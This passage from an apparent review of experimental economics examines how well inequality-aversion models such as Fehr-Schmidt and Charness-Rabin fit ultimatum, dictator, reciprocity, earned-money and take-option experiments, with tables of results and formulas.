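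They also object to the critics' alternative explanation, that people bring various social norms into the laboratory and the wording of the experiment triggers one of them. Any division in the ultimatum game can be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing her behaviour alone. The explanation is therefore compatible with any result unless a theory specifies which norm applies.

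In the second reply, *Blaming the Messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) defend proposing bold theories and testing them later. They compared four studies that had estimated α and β from new data. The averages were mostly close to the assumed ones, but a representative Dutch sample had much higher values of both, and a bargaining experiment found a β of 0.66 for proposers and 0.12 for responders. None of the four studies compared the whole distribution of weights with the assumed one. Eckel and Gintis also propose that people read the social context from cues in the experiment and adopt preferences to match. This defends social preferences in general but gives up the idea that a person has the same α and β in every game.

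Binmore and Shaked answered in a short rejoinder that neither reply had disputed any of their facts. This is fair as far as the weights go, since Fehr and Schmidt agree that other weights would have fitted the ultimatum game equally well. Binmore and Shaked had shown that the 1999 exercise was a check for consistency and not a measurement, but they had not shown that the model predicts worse than self-interest. By their own account it does no worse in the market games or in the pot without punishment, and self-interest can't explain rejected offers. Neither side offered evidence about whether one person's weights hold in a second game, and the results from Royal Holloway suggest that they mostly don't.

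### Estimates from forty articles

The July 2022 version of Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* covered 85 estimates from 26 articles, and the December version covered 289 estimates from 40 articles. The average α rose only from 0.426 to 0.467, and the average β in December was 0.331.

Both averages are clearly positive, as Fehr and Schmidt assumed, but the estimates vary widely around them, and almost none of that variation comes from the limited size of the samples. About 40% of the estimates of α (57 of 145) are zero or negative. Each estimate summarises a whole sample, so this does not mean that 40% of people have a negative α. Where a study estimated both weights, α was larger than β in only 57 of 140 pairs, and the correlation between them was 0.04.

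The average α also depends on the method. A simpler calculation, which gives more weight to articles that report many estimates, yields 0.30. Imprecise studies with large negative values of α seem to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this gives 0.34 for α and 0.40 for β, making β the larger of the two. Nunnari and Pozzi don't regard the absence of these studies as compelling evidence that researchers or journals held results back, since some experiments, such as the one by Blanco and colleagues, can't produce negative values of α.

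The kind of task accounts for part of the variation, and the gap between games and allocation tasks is clear in the raw estimates too:

| Task | Mean α | Median α | Mean β | Median β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which others' choices also affect the payoffs | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| One person chooses an allocation | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

When one person chooses an allocation, more than half of the estimates of α are negative, meaning that people put positive weight on the money of those ahead of them, as Charness and Rabin claim. Nunnari and Pozzi interpret the high α in games as a mixture of concern for equality and reciprocity. They suggest that β is higher in allocation tasks because people feel worse about being ahead when they alone determine the outcome.

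They found no significant difference between students and other people, which is surprising because inequality aversion is rare in most of the student samples that Fehr and Charness tabulate. But only about a quarter of the studies included non-students, and those studies used different tasks, so the comparison is weak.

### The same people months later

Weights that differ between tasks might still be stable when the same person repeats the same task. Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk (2019) tested this by having the same students choose between allocations in two sessions three months apart. Their formula had separate terms for reciprocity, so that retaliation would not inflate α. They found three types of people in both sessions. Nunnari and Pozzi quote one set of the estimates, in which the average α is −0.04 but none of the three types has an α at that average. In that set,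 40% of people have an α of −0.159 and would pay about 19 cents to give a richer person a dollar, 47% have −0.065 and would pay about 7 cents, and 12% have 0.437 and would pay about 30 cents to take a dollar away from a richer person.

Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, also report that the types they found in Denmark and Switzerland are stable over time, although the types' shares changed somewhat between the two Swiss studies.

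This is compatible with the results from Royal Holloway, because repeating a task is a much easier test than changing it. Blanco and colleagues mention the same pattern in research on risk. People who repeated one risk task at a later date showed stable attitudes, but in another experiment, attitudes measured in an auction did not match those measured by a different procedure.

### When a preference depends on the task

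The differences between tasks are large enough to change predictions. A responder with the average α from allocation tasks, 0.12, should accept anything above 10% of the sum in the ultimatum game. With the average α from games, 0.63, she should refuse anything below 28%. Economists have used weights like these to design contracts and redistribution policies, so their advice could depend on which experiment the weights came from.

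One response is that people have no stable preferences of this kind. Another is that they have several stable motives, such as concern for the poor and a wish to repay good or bad treatment, and that each task brings out a different mixture. Blanco and colleagues think the choice between these views may be a matter of taste, but it has some practical consequences. If there are several motives, a formula that separates them should give steadier weights, and the low α that Bruhin and colleagues found after allowing for reciprocity is some evidence for this. If the motives are too many or too specific to list, α and β are best treated as summaries of behaviour in one family of tasks. A researcher could then use dictator choices to predict other dictator choices, but would not know in advance which new games belong to the same family.

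## The same offer made on purpose or by chance

When Fehr and Schmidt inferred α from rejected offers, they may have measured retaliation as well as a dislike of being behind. An experimenter can separate the two by keeping the payoffs fixed and changing how the offer is made. A responder in the ultimatum game who must choose between (2, 8) and (0, 0) faces the same two allocations whether the proposer picked the offer or a machine drew it at random, so any distributional model predicts the same choice in both cases.

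### Offers drawn at random

Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, compared responders who received offers chosen by a proposer with responders who knew that a random device had generated theirs. Responders demanded significantly more when a person had made the offer, although some refused positive but unequal offers in both conditions.

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder's α can be calculated from the lowest offer she accepts. If she refuses anything below $3 out of $10 from a person but accepts as little as $1 from a random device, her α is 0.75 in the first case and 0.125 in the second. Yet the model assumes she cares only about payoffs, which don't depend on how the offer was made.

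Camerer and Thaler (1995), in *Anomalies*, conclude that responders reject stingy offers only if they know that the proposer chose them. That is too strong if some of Blount's responders also refused random offers. Inequality aversion alone could explain these refusals, but so could people's tendency to blame others for bad luck. In an experiment by Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013), in *Why Blame?*, one person chose between a lottery and a safe asset on behalf of a second person, who then divided money between the first person and a third. Those dividing the money blamed the first person for events outside that person's control. A responder who refuses a random offer may likewise be taking out her disappointment on the proposer.

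Some early experiments found that intentions matter, but Fehr and Schmidt cite two, by Gary Bolton, Jordi Brandts and others, that found no evidence of this.

### What else the proposer could have offered

*On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) used four games in which the proposer was always a person. In each game, the proposer could offer the responder 2 and keep 8. The alternative offer differed from game to game, and one game had no alternative.

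| The proposer's other option | Responders who rejected (2, 8) |
|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 44% |
| (8, 2) | 27% |
| None | 18% |
| (0, 10) | 9% |

In all four games the responder chose between (2, 8) and (0, 0), so under a distributional model the rejection rate should be the same in each. With the distribution of preferences that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, that rate would be 70%. But responders were about five times as likely to reject (2, 8) when the proposer had passed over an equal split as when the proposer had passed over the chance to keep everything.

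The 18% who refused when the proposer had no choice are the most likely to have been motivated by inequality aversion, since the offer revealed nothing about the proposer. But in Charness and Rabin's experiment, none of 36 people chose (0, 0) over (200, 800). Those participants were not responding to an offer, so presenting the choice as a proposal may itself encourage people to refuse.

*A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* also examines games of this kind and finds that the payoff responders feel entitled to depends on the alternatives open to the proposer.

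### Weights that stand in for intentions

Fehr and Schmidt anticipated part of this problem by allowing α and β to be read as shorthand for responses to intentions. People usually judge an intention by how unequal its result is, so someone who wants to punish bad intentions will act as if she disliked being behind, and someone who wants to reward good ones will act as if she disliked being ahead.

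The drawback is that the weights then depend on whether someone made the offer on purpose. Fehr and Schmidt accept that α differed between Blount's two conditions, and claim only that the weights stay constant when people make their offers deliberately.

Falk and colleagues' results undermine that fallback. The proposer chose deliberately in three of their four games, yet to explain the rejections, the share of responders with an α above 1/3 would have to be 44% in one, 27% in another and 9% in the third. Researchers can still use an α measured in the ordinary ultimatum game to predict behaviour in similar bargaining games, but they would need a new estimate whenever the proposer's options changed, even if every offer was deliberate.

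### Helping after a kind or a selfish move

People who reject an offer give up money to hurt someone. Charness and Rabin also tested whether another person's behaviour changes the willingness to help. Participants chose between (400, 400) and (375, 750), with the chooser's payoff listed first here and in the table. Choosing (375, 750) meant giving up 25 to bring the other person 350 more. In some versions, the other person moved first and could either end the game with a fixed allocation or let the chooser decide. The table shows the share who chose (375, 750).

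| What the other person gave up to let her choose | Barcelona | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the other person had no move | 48% of 48 | 50% of 32 |
| (0, 725) | 38% of 42 | |
| (0, 800) | 38% of 42 | |
| (0, 750) | | 39% of 36 |
| (550, 550) | 7% of 44 | 18% of 22 |

A first mover who turned down (550, 550) was presumably hoping for 750, and left the chooser with at most 400. After this selfish move, the share of choosers willing to help fell from 48% to 7% in Barcelona and from 50% to 18% in Berkeley. Charness and Rabin call this concern withdrawal, meaning that people stop making sacrifices for someone who has been unwilling to make them.

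Kind first moves had no matching effect. A first mover who gave up (0, 800) was certain to end up with less, since she could then get at most 750, while the chooser went from nothing to at least 375. Yet people were somewhat less likely to help after such moves than when the other person had no move, and the difference could be chance. In two other pairs of games, the share who helped after a kind first move fell from 33% to 25% in one pair and rose from 73% to 78% in the other.

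Choosers in one pair of games seem to show gratitude. When they chose between (800, 0) and (400, 400), 22% split the money evenly if the other person had no move, and 55% did so if the other person had given up (0, 800) to let them choose. In a third version, the first mover could only impose (800, 0) or let the chooser decide. Letting the chooser decide was no sacrifice, since the first mover would get nothing from (800, 0) anyway, and all 32 first movers did it. Even so, 56% of choosers split evenly. Charness and Rabin say this result puzzles them.

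Kindness did make people less willing to do harm. People chose between (400, 400) and (400, 750) at no cost to themselves. Inequality aversion predicts (400, 400), and 31% chose it when there had been no first move. Only 6% chose it after the other person had kindly given up (0, 750). After the other person had selfishly turned down (550, 550), 33% chose it, barely more than with no first move, even though punishment was free.

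Charness and Rabin suspect that people feel less responsible for an outcome when someone else has helped cause it, so some of the fall in helping may have nothing to do with blame. Across the two cities, 49% chose (375, 750) when the other person had no move, 38% did so after a kind move and 11% after a selfish one. If shared responsibility explains the first drop, of 11 percentage points, the selfish move explains the further drop of 27 points.

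The procedure may have muted people's reactions. Choosers decided before learning what the first mover had done, knowing that their choice would count only if it was needed. Only 4% of first movers in Barcelona and 14% in Berkeley turned down (550, 550), so most choosers were responding to a selfish move that never took place. Charness and Rabin doubt that this mattered much, and other experiments on the method have had mixed results. The procedure might help explain why only 6 of 58 people chose (0, 0) over (200, 800) if the other person refused an equal split.

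In two three-person games, people retaliated at no cost to themselves. A first mover could give everyone 800 or let a third person choose how to divide money between the first mover and a bystander. The third person received 400 whichever division they chose.

In one game, people could give the first mover 100 and the bystander 1200, or the first mover 1200 and the bystander 200. The second option has a higher total and a higher lowest payoff, so social-welfare preferences favour it. Fehr and Schmidt's model favours it too, because it leaves the chooser less far ahead of the poorest person. But 80% of 15 people gave the first mover 100. In the other game, the lower payoff was 200 if it went to the first mover and 100 if it went to the bystander, and 86% of 21 people gave it to the first mover. In both games, most people gave the lower payoff to the person who had been greedy, whether or not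 that made the division more equal.

### The reciprocity parameter

Charness and Rabin's two-person formula has a third parameter, θ, for these responses. If the other person has misbehaved, meaning that she has violated the standards of social-welfare preferences, the weight on her payoff falls by θ:

ρ becomes ρ − θ, and σ becomes σ − θ

The formula contains no reward for good behaviour, which fits the weak effect of kind moves.

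The printed sign of θ conflicts with the formula. The text sets θ above zero, so that misbehaviour lowers both weights, but the table of estimates gives −0.111, or −0.089 if σ is fixed at zero, and the text describes the estimate as significantly negative. In the formula as written, a negative θ would mean that people become kinder to those who mistreat them. The most likely explanation is that the regression coded misbehaviour as 1, while the formula codes it as −1. The choices clearly show that misbehaviour reduces helping, so the estimate is best read as a fall of 0.111 in each weight.

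With that reading, ρ falls from 0.424 to 0.313 after misbehaviour, and σ falls from 0.023 to −0.088. Adding θ improves the log-likelihood from −527.7 to −523.1, which is statistically significant but small beside the gain of about 65 from letting people care about someone poorer than themselves.

The fitted formula also understates the effect of misbehaviour in the games that show it best. It predicts that 44% of people choose (375, 750) when the other person has no move and 30% after misbehaviour, compared with 49% and 11% in the experiments. It cannot explain typical rejections in the ultimatum game either, because a responder with a weight of −0.088 refuses only offers below about 7.5% of the sum. The formula uses one θ for everybody, which averages the people who retaliate strongly with the many who do not retaliate at all.

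### Models of reciprocity

The parameter θ applies after misbehaviour, but the researcher has to decide which moves count as misbehaviour. Matthew Rabin's 1993 model of fairness derives this from the game. Each player compares what the other's action gives her with an equitable payoff, midway between the best and the worst she could have received from efficient outcomes. If she gets more than that, the other player has been kind, and if she gets less, the other player has been unkind. Her utility is

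own payoff + (the other's kindness to her) × (1 + her kindness to the other)

If one player's kindness is negative, the other raises her utility by being unkind in return. Kindness is a fraction, so it matters less relative to money as the sums grow, which fits the lower rejection rates at very high stakes.

Whether a player's action is kind depends on how she expected the other player to respond. A proposer who offers $2 expecting a rejection has different intentions from one who expects the offer to be accepted. Utility therefore depends on beliefs as well as payoffs. Fehr and Charness note that this makes such preferences hard to identify, because the beliefs arise from the game.

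Rabin's model covers only two players who move at the same time. When Fehr and Schmidt apply it to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, it allows the second player to cooperate after the first has defected, but it rules out a second player who cooperates only if the first did. In practice, second players cooperate if the first player did and defect if the first player defected. Later models by Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger, and by Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher, avoid this problem.

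These two successors judge kindness differently, and the four games of Falk and colleagues show why the difference matters. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger keep the midpoint as the standard. If the responder would accept either offer, the midpoint is 3.5 when the alternative to an offer of 2 is 5, and it is 5 when the alternative is 8. The offer of 2 falls short by 1.5 in the first case and by 3 in the second, so responders should reject it more often when the alternative is 8. They rejected it less often, 27% of the time compared with 44% when the alternative was 5.

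Falk and Fischbacher instead compare the two players' payoffs and ask whether the proposer could reasonably have offered more. In their model, the responder doesn't resent a proposer for refusing to end up behind. That explains why proposers who passed over (8, 2) were rejected less often than those who passed over (5, 5). The model also keeps some inequality aversion, which it needs to explain the 18% rejection rate when the proposer had no choice.

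Charness and Rabin's many-person model combines reciprocity with social-welfare preferences. Each player earns demerits for falling short of a standard of concern for others. Other players then put less weight on her payoff, and may want to reduce it. Charness and Rabin admit that the model is complicated and has too many free parameters to be much use for fitting data.

### Spite and moral concern

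Recent work has returned to rejections without using reciprocity. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, combine Fehr and Schmidt's α, which they call spite, with a moral concern, κ. The moral concern is the weight a person puts on what she would earn if everyone acted as she does. They set β to zero, in line with an earlier estimate for the average participant. If money is valued in a straight line, a responder accepts a share s when

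(1 − κ)s ≥ α(1 − 2s), that is, if s ≥ α/(1 − κ + 2α)

This holds as long as her threshold is no higher than the offer she would make herself. When κ = 0, her threshold is the same as Fehr and Schmidt's.

A responder with α = 0 accepts every positive offer unless κ is 1, so moral concern alone doesn't produce rejections. But it makes a spiteful responder reject more offers. With α = 0.2, she rejects offers below 14% of the sum if κ is 0 and below 22% if κ is 0.5. This happens because κ reduces the weight on the money she receives but not on her dislike of being behind, so the effect depends on how the formula combines the two.

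The model can explain why both generous and selfish people reject offers. Using estimates from an earlier experiment, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe sorted people into three types and predicted that two would reject low offers, one that would give nothing as a dictator and one that would give a substantial share. This fits two studies cited by Capraro and Rodriguez Lara (2025), which found that the lowest offer a person accepts is not strongly related to her generosity in other games. However, the model predicts lower acceptance thresholds than earlier experiments found, perhaps partly because it leaves out retaliation.

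The moral term could explain part of the effect of intentions. Someone who would never offer $2 can imagine a world of people like herself, where refusing $2 loses nothing because nobody would offer it. If chance sets the offers, or $2 is the only possible offer, refusing it would destroy money even in that world, so she has more reason to accept. But the moral term doesn't explain why people in the three-person games gave the lower payoff to whoever had been greedy, when their own payoff was 400 either way.

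## Dividing money that somebody earned

In the dictator games described so far, the experimenter supplied the money, so neither person had a better claim to it. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) had dictators earn it first by taking a 17-question exam. They built on an earlier game by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, who kept dictators' choices secret even from the experimenter and still found that about 40% shared unearned money. Dictators who had earned their money shared less than those in previous studies, and when their choices were also secret, 95% kept everything.

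That comparison is between experiments by different researchers, but Oxoby and Spraggon (2004), in *Yours, Mine, and Ours*, made it within one experiment with 168 pairs of students. In one version the dictator took a 20-question exam, in another the recipient took it, and in a third the experimenters set the sum at random. Up to eight correct answers earned $10, nine to fourteen earned $20, and fifteen or more earned $40.

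Every dictator who had earned the money gave nothing, although all of them had earned at least $20. The table shows the other two versions.

| Sum | Gave nothing (random sum) | Gave nothing (recipient earned it) | Gave more than half (recipient earned it) | Most common gift (recipient earned it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 35% | 38% | 13% | nothing |
| $20 | 26% | 3% | 31% | 50% |
| $40 | 11% | 0% | 63% | 75% |

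When the sum was random, dictators gave 20% on average and nobody gave more than half. Recipients could earn $10 without answering any exam question correctly, and dictators treated those who had earned $10 much like those who had taken no exam. They were far more generous to recipients who had earned $20 or $40.

Bradley Ruffle found a milder version of this effect in 1998. Recipients took a general knowledge quiz, and the dictator had $10 to divide if the recipient scored in the top half and $4 otherwise. According to Oxoby and Spraggon, dictators gave an average of 45% to high scorers and 23% to low scorers, compared with 34% when the sum was determined randomly. Dictators seem to have rewarded a good score and penalised a bad one about equally.

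James Konow (2000) had both people prepare letters so that he could measure how much each had contributed, and dictators tilted the division towards those contributions. An older experiment on Austrian army recruits, which Fehr and Charness describe, suggests that people compromise between contributions and equality. When one person had done 62.5% of the work, better performers who could decide the division took 54.5% of the money on average, and worse performers who could decide took 42.7%. Both took less than they could have justified, since better performers could have claimed 62.5% for their contribution and worse performers could have claimed an equal share. Many psychological experiments of that period deceived participants, for instance about whether they had a real partner, but Fehr and Charness report that later experiments without deception also find that people respect earned claims.

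### The same payoffs, different gifts

A dictator dividing $40 can choose from the same allocations no matter who earned the money. In a distributional model, her choice therefore doesn't depend on who earned it.

No choice of weights avoids this problem. For the linear versions of the models to fit Oxoby and Spraggon's results for $40, nobody could have a ρ (or β) above 0.5 when the dictator had earned the money, but 63% of people would need a σ of at least 0.5 when the recipient had earned it. Fehr and Schmidt's model doesn't allow a positive σ.

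Charness and Rabin's reciprocity parameter doesn't help either, because a recipient who took no exam hasn't misbehaved. Oxoby and Spraggon attribute the large gifts to reciprocity, arguing that a recipient who works hard for money she may never receive is trusting the dictator. That may partly explain the gifts, but not why dictators kept everything they had earned themselves.

### Effort as a cost

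Defenders of the models can reply that the payoffs were not really the same, because taking an exam is work. Suppose the work cost the dictator the equivalent of c dollars. An inequality-averse dictator with β above 0.5 then equalises what is left of the sum S after that cost, so she passes (S − c)/2. If S is $10 and c is $4, she passes $3, and each person ends up $3 better off.

This explains why dictators who earned the money give less, but not why some give nothing. A dictator passes nothing only if c, her cost of taking the exam, is at least as large as S, the sum earned, so an exam that earned $40 would have to cost her at least $40. If the recipient took the exam, the same dictator passes (S + c)/2. The most common gift in that case, $30 out of $40, implies a cost of only $20. The two estimates don't agree, and answering twenty questions probably didn't cost students either amount.

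A better test has people contribute money instead of work, so that everybody knows what each contribution cost. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) gave 96 first-year students at the Norwegian School of Economics and Business Administration 300 kroner each, about $50. A computer randomly assigned each student a rate of return that either doubled or quadrupled whatever she invested. She played two games with different partners and could invest 0, 100 or 200 kroner in each, up to 300 in total. She kept whatever she didn't invest. In each game, both partners then saw the two investments and rates of return, and each proposed a division of the joint product. The computer picked one proposal to determine the payment.

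An invented example shows what different ideas of fairness imply. One person invests 100 at a return of 4 and the other invests 50 at a return of 2, so they produce 400 and 100, for a total of 500.

| Rule | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 250 | 250 |
| Equal final incomes, counting the investments as costs | 275 | 225 |
| In proportion to investment | 333 | 167 |
| In proportion to output | 400 | 100 |

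To equalise final incomes, the dictator refunds both investments and splits the remaining 350 evenly, which gives the first person 100 + 175 = 275. In general, the first person's share of the product X is

1/2 + (q₁ − q₂)/(2X)

where q₁ and q₂ are the two investments. Fehr and Charness argue from this that inequality aversion already contains some respect for merit, since whoever invests more gets more, and a lucky rate of return earns nothing extra. This is true, but the credit is small. Investing twice as much brings the first person only 50 more than the second, whereas dividing in proportion to investment brings her 167 more.

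In the actual experiment, the credit was probably smaller still. Of the 96 students, 85 invested all 300 kroner, putting 200 into one game and 100 into the other. Any two of these students had the same total costs, so equal final incomes required an even split, even when one had invested twice as much as the other in the game whose earnings they were dividing. But students saw only what their partner had invested in that game, so some may have considered that game in isolation.

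### Three ideas of a fair share

Cappelen and colleagues consider three ideals of fairness. Strict egalitarians think the fair division is always equal. Liberal egalitarians hold people responsible for their choices but not their luck, so they divide in proportion to investment. Libertarians think people should keep what they produce, including the part that comes from a lucky rate of return.

Each person weighs her ideal against her own income. If y is what she keeps, m is what she considers her fair share and φ is the weight she puts on fairness, her utility is

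U = y − φ(y − m)²/(2X)

She does best by keeping the smaller of m + X/φ and the whole product. Suppose the first person in the example above divides the 500 and her φ is 5. She keeps 100 more than she thinks is fair, for a total of 350 if she is a strict egalitarian, 433 if she is a liberal egalitarian and all 500 if she is a libertarian. All three types care equally about fairness, but anyone who looked only at the gifts would call the libertarian selfish.

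The average gift can't be used to tell which ideals people hold, because each ideal implies an average fair gift of half. Cappelen and colleagues therefore looked at how gifts changed with the two players' investments and rates of return. They estimated that 43.5% of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. Leaving out any one ideal made the formula fit much worse. They also estimated that about 35% put so little weight on fairness that they would usually give nothing, about 35% would mostly act on their ideal, and the rest would compromise.

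These shares are rough, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points. Because 75 of the 96 students gave less than any of the ideals required, the researchers couldn't tell which ideal a particular student held. In a later study of Norwegian and German students, which Fehr and Charness cite, only 22.5% were strict egalitarians and 35% were libertarians.

People don't seem to choose fairness ideals mainly as an excuse to keep more money. Cappelen and colleagues calculated that someone who always chose the ideal that suited them best could justify keeping 59.3% on average when the partners differed in investment or luck, compared with 50% when they didn't. Students kept 73% when the partners differed and 71% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

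### Putting a fair share into the formula

Fehr and Charness show that Fehr and Schmidt's formula can incorporate these ideals if a person compares her payoff with her fair share instead of with the other person's payoff:

U = y − α · max(m − y, 0) − β · max(y − m, 0)

When the ideal is an equal split, this is the original model with both weights doubled, because a dictator who is $1 above half is $2 ahead of the recipient. A similar repair to Charness and Rabin's model would give priority to whoever is furthest below her fair share.

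The repair predicts the direction of the results on earned money, since a dictator who did all the work can think that all the money is hers. Its estimates fit the size of the results less well. If the dictator earned everything, only strict egalitarians have a reason to give, and in Cappelen and colleagues' function they give something if φ is above 2. By their estimates, φ is above 2 for about 65% of people, so about 28% of dictators should give something (65% of the 43.5% who are strict egalitarians). None did in Oxoby and Spraggon's experiment, and 5% did in Cherry and colleagues'. If the recipient earned everything, dictators of the other two types should give more than half if φ is above 2. These are about 37% of dictators, and Oxoby and Spraggon found about 40%. The students came from different countries and did different tasks, so neither comparison is exact, but the low giving by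 dictators who earned everything may mean that some strict egalitarians believe in equal shares only when both people have contributed.

The formula omits the most important step, which is determining m. Fehr and Schmidt accepted that equality and equity can differ, and once participants have claims to compare, the researcher must supply a theory of what people deserve. Even for an exam, it is unclear how to apply the three ideals, because a high score may reflect effort, which a liberal egalitarian would reward, or talent and good schooling, which she might regard as luck. If researchers can choose m freely after seeing the gifts, they can make the formula fit almost any result.

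Fehr and Charness also object that Cappelen and colleagues assumed the three ideals in advance, and would prefer to infer each person's idea of a fair share from her choices. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found that most people hold views between the ideals and few are strict egalitarians or libertarians.

But the repair does describe many of the people whom the usual tests classify as inequality-averse. In a study by Fehr, Epper and Senn that Fehr and Charness cite, 60% of them showed some concern for merit, for example by giving more to a better performer, and only 40% always chose equal payoffs. So most inequality-averse people seem to consider an equal division fair when nobody has earned anything, but not to pursue equality in every situation.

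### Merit and luck in sixty countries

Most of this evidence comes from students in rich countries. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Each participant acted as a spectator who could move money between two workers, one of whom had $6 and the other nothing. In one version a lottery had decided who got the $6, and in another the more productive worker had got it. In a third version a lottery decided again, but each dollar given to the poorer worker cost the richer one $2.

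Both models predict that a spectator will treat a lucky worker and a productive one the same. In Charness and Rabin's model, anyone who puts any weight on the lowest payoff should choose $3 each in both versions, since moving the money is free.

Rutar (2026), in *The world's inequality paradox*, reports the published study's results on a scale from 0 for equal payoffs to 1 for leaving all $6 with one worker. Spectators left an average inequality of 0.366 after the lottery and 0.678 when the difference reflected productivity. The average gaps were about $2.20 and $4.07, respectively.

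Mercer (2026) reports in *Merit or luck?* that making transfers costly raised inequality by only 14%. Each dollar that reached the poorer worker reduced the total by a dollar, so a spectator with Charness and Rabin's preferences would transfer nothing if δ, the weight on the lowest payoff, were below 0.5. The small effect suggests that most people who redistribute care more about the lowest payoff than about the total, as Charness and Rabin's participants did. The model accounts for the cost of helping reasonably well, but its main failure is that it doesn't account for who deserved the money.

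Across all the countries, 37% of people were meritocrats, who accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck. Another 37% were libertarians, who in this sense accept both, and 27% were egalitarians, who accept neither. The shares varied widely by country: 70% of people in Canada were meritocrats, while 71% in China and 64% in Viet Nam were libertarians. A model that ignores the source of the money loses little accuracy where people treat luck and merit alike. Pamela Jakiela found a similar difference between societies in dictator games. American students gave a larger share to people who had produced the money by effort than to people who had produced it by rolling a die, but villagers in Kenya treated the two cases alike.

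The high share of libertarians in China may partly reflect the design. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) suggest that Chinese participants are more reluctant to make an active choice, and a spectator who does nothing leaves the inequality in place. In their experiment with students at elite universities in China and France, Chinese students more often left the money as it was, whether the starting division was very unequal or fairly equal. If this is right, some of the people classified as libertarians have no settled view that people deserve what they gain by luck. In a separate study, Ferreira, Gisselquist and Tarp (2025) found that people in Viet Nam and Mozambique accept inequality from merit more readily than inequality from luck.

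People who agree that only merit should count may still disagree about who has earned what. Andre (2021) found that people judge merit by what others did, without correcting for circumstances that encouraged or discouraged them. They see a worker who tries less hard because her pay rate is lower as less deserving, even though the lower rate was bad luck. Predicting how someone will divide money therefore requires knowing which facts she takes into account, as well as her idea of fairness.

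Spectators also have no money of their own at stake, so these studies show what people think is fair, not how much they would give up for it. In the study by Fehr, Epper and Senn, people who were selfish when dividing money that nobody had earned were also very selfish when somebody had earned it, whatever they might have chosen as spectators.

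## When the giver may also take

Distributional models leave out the menu of options as well as the source of the money. Nicholas Bardsley was the first to change the menu of a dictator game by letting dictators take money from the recipient. They could give up to seven units or take up to two. List independently ran a similar experiment in 2005 with students at the University of Maryland. In both experiments, people gave much less when they could also take.

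In List's experiment, both people received $5 and the dictator received another $5. In the ordinary version, she could pass any part of the extra $5 in steps of 50 cents. A second group of dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, and a third could take up to $5. The last group had the same options as the third, but both people first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for 30 minutes, the dictator earning $10 and the recipient $5.

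| Dictator's options | Dictators | Gave something | Median transfer | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.00 | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0 | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$4.50 | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | $0 | −$1.00 |

Letting dictators take $1 as well as give halved the share who gave. The averages List reports imply that, of the 46 dictators who had this option, 16 gave, 20 did nothing and 10 took the dollar. When dictators could take up to $5, nearly twice as many took the full amount as took the dollar in the $1 version. When the dictator and the recipient had both earned their money, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took and 28% took something.

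The ordinary version had only 24 dictators, but in 2013 Alexander Cappelen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a representative sample of Danish adults. Engel's meta-analysis found no significant effect of letting dictators take, but Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed his data in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* (2014) and found that it significantly reduced giving.

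### What the models predict

In List's experiment, each dictator starts with $10 and each recipient with $5, so a gift of $2.50 makes their payoffs equal. In the linear versions of both models, a dictator either gives at least that much or keeps as much as the rules allow. Almost no dictator should therefore leave the payoffs unchanged when she can take money, but 43% of those who could take $1 did.

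Curved versions of the models allow people to give less or do nothing, but they still can't explain why giving fell. For example, a dictator whose best gift is a quarter of the extra $5, or $1.25, has b = 1.5 in the squared version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula, scaled to the $15 total. The table compares how she and a Charness-Rabin dictator with ρ = 0.6 value each allocation.

| Choice | Allocation | Squared Fehr-Schmidt, b = 1.5 | Charness-Rabin, ρ = 0.6 |
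|---|---|---|---|
| Give $2.50 | (7.50, 7.50) | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| Give $1.25 | (8.75, 6.25) | 8.13 | 7.25 |
| Do nothing | (10, 5) | 7.50 | 7.00 |
| Take $1 | (11, 4) | 6.10 | 6.80 |
| Take $5 | (15, 0) | −7.50 | 6.00 |

Both dictators rank the taking options last. Adding them does not change the utility of the other options, so one dictator still gives $1.25 and the other still gives $2.50.

The same is true of anyone with convex preferences, meaning that an allocation halfway between two others is never worse than both of them. Since (10, 5) is halfway between (9, 6) and (11, 4), a dictator who prefers (9, 6) to (10, 5) can't also prefer (11, 4) to (10, 5). Someone who would rather give $1 than nothing therefore doesn't want to take $1. Cox, List and colleagues (2024) point out in *Moral Costs and Rational Choice* that Fehr and Schmidt's model, Bolton and Ockenfels's model and Andreoni and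 Miller's CES function all have this property. Charness and Rabin's model has it too, provided σ is no larger than ρ. All four therefore imply that about 71% of List's dictators should have given something whether or not they could take.

### Adding options that nobody chooses

Convexity is a fairly strong assumption. A dictator might have the odd but consistent ranking of (11, 4) first, (9, 6) second and (10, 5) last, perhaps because she feels equally mean whether she gives nothing or takes a dollar, and accepts that feeling only if she gains the extra dollar. She would give $1 in the ordinary game and take $1 when taking is allowed.

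But no fixed ranking allows her to switch from giving to doing nothing. The economist Amartya Sen stated the general condition, which he called property α (unrelated to Fehr and Schmidt's α). If a person chooses an option from a large menu, she must also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it, so adding options that she doesn't choose shouldn't change her choice.

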